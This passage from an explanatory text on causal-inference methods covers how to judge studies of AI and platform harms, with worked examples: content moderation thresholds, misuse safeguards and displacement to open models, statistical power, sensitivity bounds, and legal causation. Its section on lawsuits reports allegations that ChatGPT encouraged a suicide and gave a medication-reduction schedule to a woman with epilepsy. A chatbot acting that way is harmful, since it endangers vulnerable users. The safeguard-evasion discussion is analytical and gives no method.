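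Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this method on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid a comment from the default view if the score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if the score passed a higher one. The researchers tested whether people whose comments narrowly crossed the deletion threshold broke fewer rules afterwards.

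The threshold did not decide every case, because users could report low-scoring comments and other software could spare high-scoring ones. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion:

effect of deletion = (change in later violations at the threshold) / (change in the chance of deletion at the threshold)

Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 10% to 60% at the threshold, and later violations drop from 0.23 to 0.17 per person. The effect of deletion is then −0.06 / 0.5 = −0.12 violations per person. This is the same calculation as dividing an intention-to-treat effect by the share of people who took up the treatment.

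Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.12 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.15), from 0.23 just below the threshold. These people also commented 4.6 fewer times, from a base of 13. Violations per comment therefore fell by roughly a quarter, and the rest of the drop came from people writing less. After four weeks the effect on commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the effect on violations remained.

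People with an earlier violation also got a one-day suspension, which incapacitated them for that day. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded that day from their count, and these people still had fewer violations over most of the periods studied. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced violations by other participants. This is a spillover, since those participants saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone.

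The design depends on people being unable to control which side of the threshold their comments fall on. An analyst can check whether comments bunch just below it, and whether commenters on each side had behaved alike beforehand. She must also choose a range around the threshold that is wide enough to include enough people but narrow enough that they are alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used comments within 5 percentage points of the threshold and gave the closest ones the most weight.

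The outcome measure has a weakness because it relies on Facebook's own systems to count later violations. Those systems monitored people on both sides of the threshold equally, so the detection rate does not by itself bias the comparison. But people whose comments Facebook deleted would appear to have reformed if they learned to phrase their threats less plainly or made them on another site. Human reviewers could check a random sample of later comments for veiled threats, but detecting moves to another site would require data from outside Facebook.

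The result also applies only to comments near the threshold. It shows the effect of deleting a comment rather than hiding it, because Facebook already hid comments that scored slightly too low for deletion. It measures how people react to having their own comment deleted, but not how many people never post a threat because they know Facebook deletes threats, since people whose comments scored on either side of the threshold know that.

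### Estimating the misuse that safeguards prevent

For the most serious kinds of AI misuse, researchers cannot wait to count the outcomes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn the effort that its safeguards demand into an estimate of the misuse that they prevent. The developer pays skilled testers to try to get past the safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long those people would persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The expected harm is then

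*a* × *D* × Σ (share of people who spend time *t*) × (chance of success after time *t*)

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from each success. The figures below are invented, and they assume that safeguards double the time that everything takes.

| Time the person will spend | Share of people | Success without the AI system | Success with it, no safeguards | Success with it and safeguards |
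|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| 6 months | 20% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 |

A hindered person with six months gets only as far as an unhindered person gets in three, so their chance of success falls from 20% to 10%. The system adds 6.4 successes per 100 attempts without safeguards and 1.3 with them.

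Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. One assumption they list is a fixed number of attempts a year, so the estimate includes people who start and run out of time, but not those who never start because they expect the safeguards to stop them. The estimate also leaves out displacement. In the example, the safeguards prevent 5.1 successes (8.0 − 2.9). If half of the people stopped this way switched to an equally capable system without safeguards and lost no time, the safeguards would prevent only about 2.6. The developer's own system would still add just 1.3 successes, so a safety case about that system could be sound even though much of the harm had moved to another system.

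Safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to defeat because users can modify the model itself. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that they can still deter opportunistic users. In the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards and 62% of casual misusers give up. With 1,000 casual attempts and 50 skilled ones, the safeguards would stop 620 of the 1,050 attempts, but total harm would fall by 31% if each skilled attempt did 20 times as much harm as a casual one. Commey chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the 62%. The safeguards also slow down legitimate users, including people who defend computer systems, so Commey recommends measuring this friction separately from deterrence.

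Commey also models displacement as gradual. If each attacker has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute for a restricted model, the share who have found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At the baseline rate for sophisticated attackers, λ = 0.95, about 61% have a substitute within a year. Only about 8% would have one after a month, so researchers should repeat the measurement rather than rely on a short study.

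### Testing whether misuse moved to other models

Commey lists several alternatives for well-resourced attackers who cannot use one developer's model directly, including buying access through a reseller and using a comparable foreign model. A rise in attacks that use open models would not by itself show that a safeguard had pushed attackers to them, because open models may also have become cheaper or better.

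A test of displacement would start from the date a developer tightened a particular safeguard. It would count attacks from victims' reports, because the developer's log cannot contain attacks that used other models. Investigators would have to record which model each attacker used. The test would also need a comparison, such as a type of attack the safeguard did not cover. Suppose that for those other attacks, the use of open models rose by 30% over the same period while the use of the developer's model did not change. The analyst can then estimate what would have happened to the covered attacks if the safeguard had not been tightened.

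| Covered attacks a month | Before | Expected without the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer's model | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| With open models | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| Total | 150 | 165 | 135 |

The safeguard removed 60 attacks from the developer's model, and 30 of them moved to open models, so it prevented the other 30. Without the comparison, the analyst would have attributed the full rise of 45 open-model attacks to the safeguard and concluded that three-quarters of the 60 had moved.

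Resold access needs to be counted separately because the logs attribute an attack through a resold account to the account holder, even though the attack still runs on the developer's model and meets its safeguards. If a banned attacker returns through somebody else's account, the ban has not incapacitated that attacker, and the number of banned accounts overstates the number of attackers removed.

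The detection problem would also affect this test, because investigators can ask a developer for its logs but can't get them that way for a model running on an attacker's own computer. Suppose they identify the model in 60% of attacks that use the developer's service and in 20% of those that use an open model. If 60 attacks moved from the service to an open model and none stopped, the records would show a fall of 36 and a rise of 12. The analyst would conclude that only a third had moved.

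## Check the size and reliability of the estimate

A study can have a sound design and measure the right outcome but still be too imprecise to detect any effect the setting could plausibly have. Readers can often check this from a few numbers before they look at the result.

### How small an effect the study could detect

Suppose a country has about 100,000 hospital admissions for self-harm a year, and the total varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 4% for reasons unrelated to AI. An analyst compares the year before a chatbot update with the year after. Both totals vary, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 5.7% (4 × √2). Only a change of more than about 11% (1.96 × 5.7) would stand out from ordinary variation.

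Suppose also that 20% of the population uses the chatbot and that the update raises their risk of admission by 10%. If users are otherwise typical, national admissions rise by 2% (0.2 × 10%). The update has put 2,000 more people in hospital, but the increase is too small to detect in the national total.

An unchanged total would not show that the update was harmless. The confidence interval would run from −11% to +11%, and a national rise of 11% could mean a 55% rise in risk among users (11 / 0.2). If the total rose by 8%, that would be within ordinary variation, so it would not by itself show that the update caused harm. The update could have caused the whole rise only by raising users' risk by 40% or by harming people who don't use the chatbot.

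A statistically significant result would not be much more useful. If the true effect is a 2% increase, this comparison produces a significant result about 6% of the time. Significant estimates are then at least 11% in size, more than five times the true effect, and about one in six shows a decrease.

The table shows three ways to improve the comparison. It assumes that users and non-users each vary by 2% a year on their own, in addition to the variation they share.

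| Comparison | Effect to detect | Smallest significant change | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, one year before and one after | 2% | 11% | 6% |
| Whole country, five years before and five after | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 1,000 districts, half of which get the update a year later | 2% | 1.8% | 61% |
| Users against non-users, one year before and one after | 10% | 8% | 71% |

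Lengthening the series improves precision slowly. The analyst would need about 31 years on each side of the update to detect a 2% change even half the time, and much else would change in 62 years. Comparing the half of districts that received the update with the half that didn't helps more, because national shocks affect both halves and cancel out. Chance moves the count in a district with 100 admissions by about 10%, but this averages out over many districts. Comparing users with non-users avoids diluting the effect, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and the update may also affect non-users.

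Dividing an estimate by the share of people exposed is also a useful check on published results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. The paper compared monthly search-engine visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and, in a separate comparison, by 4.82% relative to French.

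About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google has about 90% of the search market. If only American Google searches were affected, visits from those searches fell by about 15% (5.45% / 0.36). Outside audits found AI Overviews on about 18% of Google searches. If they also appeared on 18% of searches that lead to Wikipedia, they would have removed 84% of the visits from searches that showed them, which is hard to believe. But people often reach Wikipedia by asking factual questions, which may trigger Overviews more often. If half of the searches that lead to Wikipedia showed an Overview, the loss would be about 30%. Some other countries also got Overviews before the end of 2024, which would lower the figure further.

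### How far the trends could diverge

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces the assumption of parallel trends with a limit on how far the trends could have diverged. In the most common version, the analyst looks at the periods before the setting changed and finds the largest change in the gap between the two groups from one period to the next. She then assumes that, had the setting stayed the same, the gap would have moved by no more than *M* times that amount in any later period.

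In the earlier fraud example, the gap between north and south moved by 0.8 from April to May and by 0.4 from May to June, before the company tightened its threshold. The estimated effect averaged −4. If *M* is 1, unrelated causes could have moved the gap by 0.8 by July, 1.6 by August and 2.4 by September, so on average they could explain 1.6 of the 4 points. If *M* is 2.5, they could explain all 4 points.

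That calculation doesn't account for chance. If the estimate of −4 had a confidence interval from −5.5 to −2.5, the interval would reach zero at an *M* of about 1.6 (2.5 / 1.6). *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) defines the breakdown value as the largest *M* at which the interval still excludes zero.

Noisy data make ordinary tests of earlier trends easier to pass but tend to widen Rambachan and Roth's intervals, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out. The breakdown value also depends on the benchmark. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) allows analysts to use the average earlier violation instead of the largest. In the fraud example the average change is 0.6, so the breakdown value would be 3.3 instead of 2.5 before allowing for chance.

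For the Wikipedia study, the breakdown values are 0.40 with German as the comparison and 0.35 with French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this robust because the limit applies separately to each of eight months. If the gap drifted in the same direction by the same amount every month, the average drift would be 4.5 monthly steps, so an *M* of 0.40 allows an average drift of 1.8 times the largest earlier monthly change. The result therefore holds under ordinary fluctuation, but not under a steady monthly drift half the size of the largest earlier monthly change.

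The study's data before the change cover only December to April, so they can't show whether English and German readers usually differ in summer. Using Japanese articles instead of German ones tripled the estimated fall from May to July, to 16.5%. Different school calendars in the US and Japan may be one reason. All three comparisons show that traffic fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

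This kind of analysis adds little to a null result. Chuai and colleagues applied it to their finding that accounts did not post less after receiving a Community Note, and reported that the conclusion held as *M* increased. But their original interval already included zero, so widening it could not change the conclusion. A more useful check would show how large a fall in posting remains possible at each value of *M*.

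### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Studies that compare users with non-users at a single time have no earlier trend to examine. They need a different calculation. Suppose people who use a chatbot's companion mode are 1.5 times as likely to be depressed as people who don't. Loneliness may lead people both to choose the mode and to become depressed. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, is the smallest strength that both of these links would need in order to explain the whole difference:

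E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.4

RR is the relative risk, the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users. To fully explain the association, loneliness would have to be at least 2.4 times as common among users and raise the risk of depression at least 2.4-fold, though one link can be weaker if the other is stronger (for example, 2-fold and 3-fold).

These are minimum values, and most real confounders would need to be stronger. Suppose 40% of users and 20% of non-users are lonely, and loneliness triples the risk. The average user's risk is then 1.8 times that of someone who is not lonely (0.6 + 0.4 × 3), and the average non-user's is 1.4 times. The ratio between users and non-users is about 1.3, so loneliness would explain more than half of the apparent effect but not all of it.

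The analyst should repeat the calculation for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the interval started at 1.1, the E-value there would be only 1.4, and a much weaker confounder could account for the result. Whether an E-value of 2.4 is reassuring depends on the subject. Earlier depression probably predicts later depression far more strongly than that, so a study that did not record it would still be unconvincing.

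### Outcomes that should not respond

A placebo test can use an outcome the setting could not have affected. If self-harm admissions rose by 6% in the districts that got a chatbot update first, the analyst can run the same comparison for appendicitis. If appendicitis admissions rose by 5%, the hospitals in those districts probably began admitting or recording more patients of every kind.

A control outcome has to respond to the same confounders as the outcome under study. Appendicitis cases would reveal a change in hospital records, but not the effect of a television drama about suicide. The setting also must not affect the control outcome. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan rejected visits to Wikipedia from other websites as a control because AI Overviews may have reduced traffic to those websites too.

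The precision of the placebo test matters too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also ran a placebo test with a pretend launch in March 2024. With French as the comparison, it showed a 1.6% increase, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The test could have detected only shifts of more than about 3.5%, so it could have missed a false effect almost as large as the 4.8% fall the study reports.

### Analysis plans and unpublished results

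An analyst who can choose among three outcomes, four comparison groups and two periods has 24 possible results. If the setting had no effect and the results were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The results overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%. Preregistration limits this risk by fixing the choices before anyone sees the results.

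An analyst can preregister sensitivity checks too. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) sets out a plan to compare productivity in firms with more and less exposure to generative AI. The plan includes Rambachan and Roth's bounds, which stops the researchers from dropping them if they are unfavourable. When the setting changed years ago, however, the data already exist, and readers have to trust that the researchers had not looked at them before preregistering.

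Researchers without a plan can still report every reasonable version of their analysis. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, withholds monthly counts below 10, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan filled them in four different ways. The estimated fall relative to German stayed between 5.45% and 5.5%.

Companies can run many tests and publish only some of them. Suppose a setting raises some harm by 2%, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. About one test in six will show no rise. If the company publishes only those tests, they will show an average fall of about 1%. Even if each published test is well run, a reader could not correct the bias without knowing how many tests went unpublished.

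According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ended a research project in 2020 after a test found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped the work because the method was flawed. That could be right, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. But if Meta had published the study, outsiders would have known about the test and could have judged the method for themselves.

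### Agreement between designs

Two studies support each other best when no single flaw could have produced both results. In a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results. The participants were volunteers and the experiment was short, but random assignment rules out seasons and language differences as explanations. Both could bias Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Wikipedia study, which covers millions of ordinary readers. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but the Wikipedia study found a much smaller one.

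Their German and French comparisons provide much less independent support for each other because both use English Wikipedia as the affected group. Anything that happened only to English-language readers in 2024 would shift both estimates in the same way.

### Questions to ask about someone else's study

1. Which setting did the study compare with which alternative, and did anyone confirm the date of the change from the system's own behaviour?
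2. Why did these people or places get the setting, and could the reason also affect the outcome?
3. How many independent groups changed? A million users in one country that changed its rules may count as one.
4. What is the smallest effect the study could have detected, and is the claimed effect plausible given how many people were exposed?
5. If the study found nothing, does its confidence interval exclude effects large enough to matter?
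6. Could the setting have affected the comparison group?
7. How far would the trends have to diverge, or how strong would a hidden confounder have to be, to erase the result?
8. Did the analysis find an effect on a date or an outcome where there should be none?
9. Did the researchers publish their plan first, and could the company that supplied the data block publication?
10. Does the conclusion concern the effect that the study measured, or has a direct effect turned into a claim about the whole country?

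### From a population to one person

Suppose a setting raises the risk of some harm by half. Among a million users, 100 would have come to harm within a year without the setting, and 150 do with it. The excess fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that exceeds the number expected without the exposure:

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3

Of the 150 cases, 50 are excess cases. Excess cases would be a majority only if the relative risk were above 2.

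This matters in American civil courts, where a plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain that some courts treat a relative risk above 2 as evidence that the exposure probably caused a particular person's illness. In 1995 a federal appeals court, interpreting California law, rejected statistical studies as proof that a drug had caused particular birth defects because the studies did not show a doubled risk. Green and colleagues note that courts adapted relative risk for this purpose, and that an epidemiologist would not use it this way.

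The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the excess fraction is not the probability that the exposure caused a given case. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the harm would have happened later without it. The excess fraction leaves out such cases when the harm would still have happened within the study period. If the setting in the example also brought forward 60 of the 100 cases that would have happened anyway, it contributed to 110 of the 150 cases, or 73%.

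*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme example with two people. The exposure hastens the death of one, who would have died before the study ended anyway, and has no effect on the other, who survives. The risk of death is one in two with or without the exposure, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death.

The excess fraction can also be lower than the share of cases a setting caused, if the setting protects some people. Suppose a chatbot prevents 30 of the 100 expected cases and causes 80 new ones. The total is again 150 and the excess fraction is still a third, but the chatbot caused 53% of the cases (80 / 150).

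If the relative risk is free of bias, the excess fraction is therefore a lower limit on the average probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court ruling about smoking and lung cancer, explains that an unbiased relative risk above 2 makes causation more likely than not for a typical plaintiff. A relative risk below 2 does not settle the matter, so the court has to look at other evidence. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* likewise argues that plaintiffs should not generally need a relative risk above 2.

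Individual plaintiffs may also be far from average. Green and colleagues cite an example in which a relative risk of about 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk for a tenth of people and a relative risk of 1.1 for everyone else. The excess fraction is 80% in the small group and 9% in the large one. If the small group were people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, the average would be misleading for almost everybody.

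### What American courts have decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes the verdict as a finding that the companies designed their services to be addictive. The judge let the verdict stand in June. The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

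California judges usually tell juries to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. The plaintiff's lawyers called Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and addiction specialist, to testify about how social media affects the brain. Meta argued that the plaintiff had faced serious difficulties well before she used its products. Both sides were arguing about how one person's life would have gone otherwise, for which no control group exists.

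The verdict is therefore not an estimate of how much the platforms' design affects young people in general. A jury can find that a design harmed one person even if its average effect is small, and another jury can find that it didn't harm someone else. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in the state's consumer-protection case. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about safety, which doesn't require proof that an app made a particular child ill.

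Lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. So far these are allegations. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers, so no jury weighed the evidence on causation in those cases.

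The evidence will probably be stronger in the epilepsy case than in cases of suicide. If the woman with epilepsy followed the schedule and died of a seizure, each causal step would be fairly easy to check, though the court would still have to ask whether she would have stopped her medicine without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a person who confides in a chatbot may already be in danger. Studies of companion apps have the same selection problem.

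These plaintiffs have chat records that show every message and when it arrived. People exposed to a chemical rarely have such a detailed record of their exposure. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), the current edition of the judges' manual, describes a discipline devoted to estimating how much of a substance reached a person. However, a chat record can't show what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

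The complaints are also often about design. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. To test such a claim, a court should compare the chatbot with a safer version of itself, such as one that ends a dangerous conversation and alerts someone, rather than with no chatbot at all.

Researchers could test part of this with experiments. According to the judges' manual, epidemiologists mostly observe people because exposing them to a suspected poison would be unethical. A chatbot company can randomly assign users to two settings it believes are safe, and routinely does so to improve its product. Suicide is too rare for most such tests to detect an effect on it, but they could show which setting more often leads people in distress to seek help.

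### What European regulators ask

European regulators act on risks before anyone has proved harm. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider "actual or foreseeable" effects, including harm to public health, mental wellbeing, elections and children, and how severe and probable each effect is. They must also examine how the design, functioning and use of their services, including their recommendation and moderation systems, contribute to the risks.

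Article 35 then requires reasonable and effective measures against the risks and lists testing and adapting algorithms among the options. Whether such a measure is effective usually depends on its universal effect.

In February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spend on the app at night. The Commission did not have to show that these features had made any particular child ill, or how much they had raised the rate of any illness. Time spent at night is evidence that children use the app heavily, but identifying which feature keeps them there requires a comparison.

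The EU's AI Act uses another standard for individual incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. This threshold is sensible because waiting for a study would delay warnings about a dangerous system. It also means a rising number of reports is not an estimate of how much harm such systems cause.

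The Digital Services Act doesn't require companies to compare a setting with an alternative when they assess its risks. A company can list infinite scroll as a risk and a screen-time reminder as the remedy without estimating how much either changes what users do. On the Chinese video platform described earlier, reminders to go to bed increased late-night viewing, which the company would not have known without a control group.
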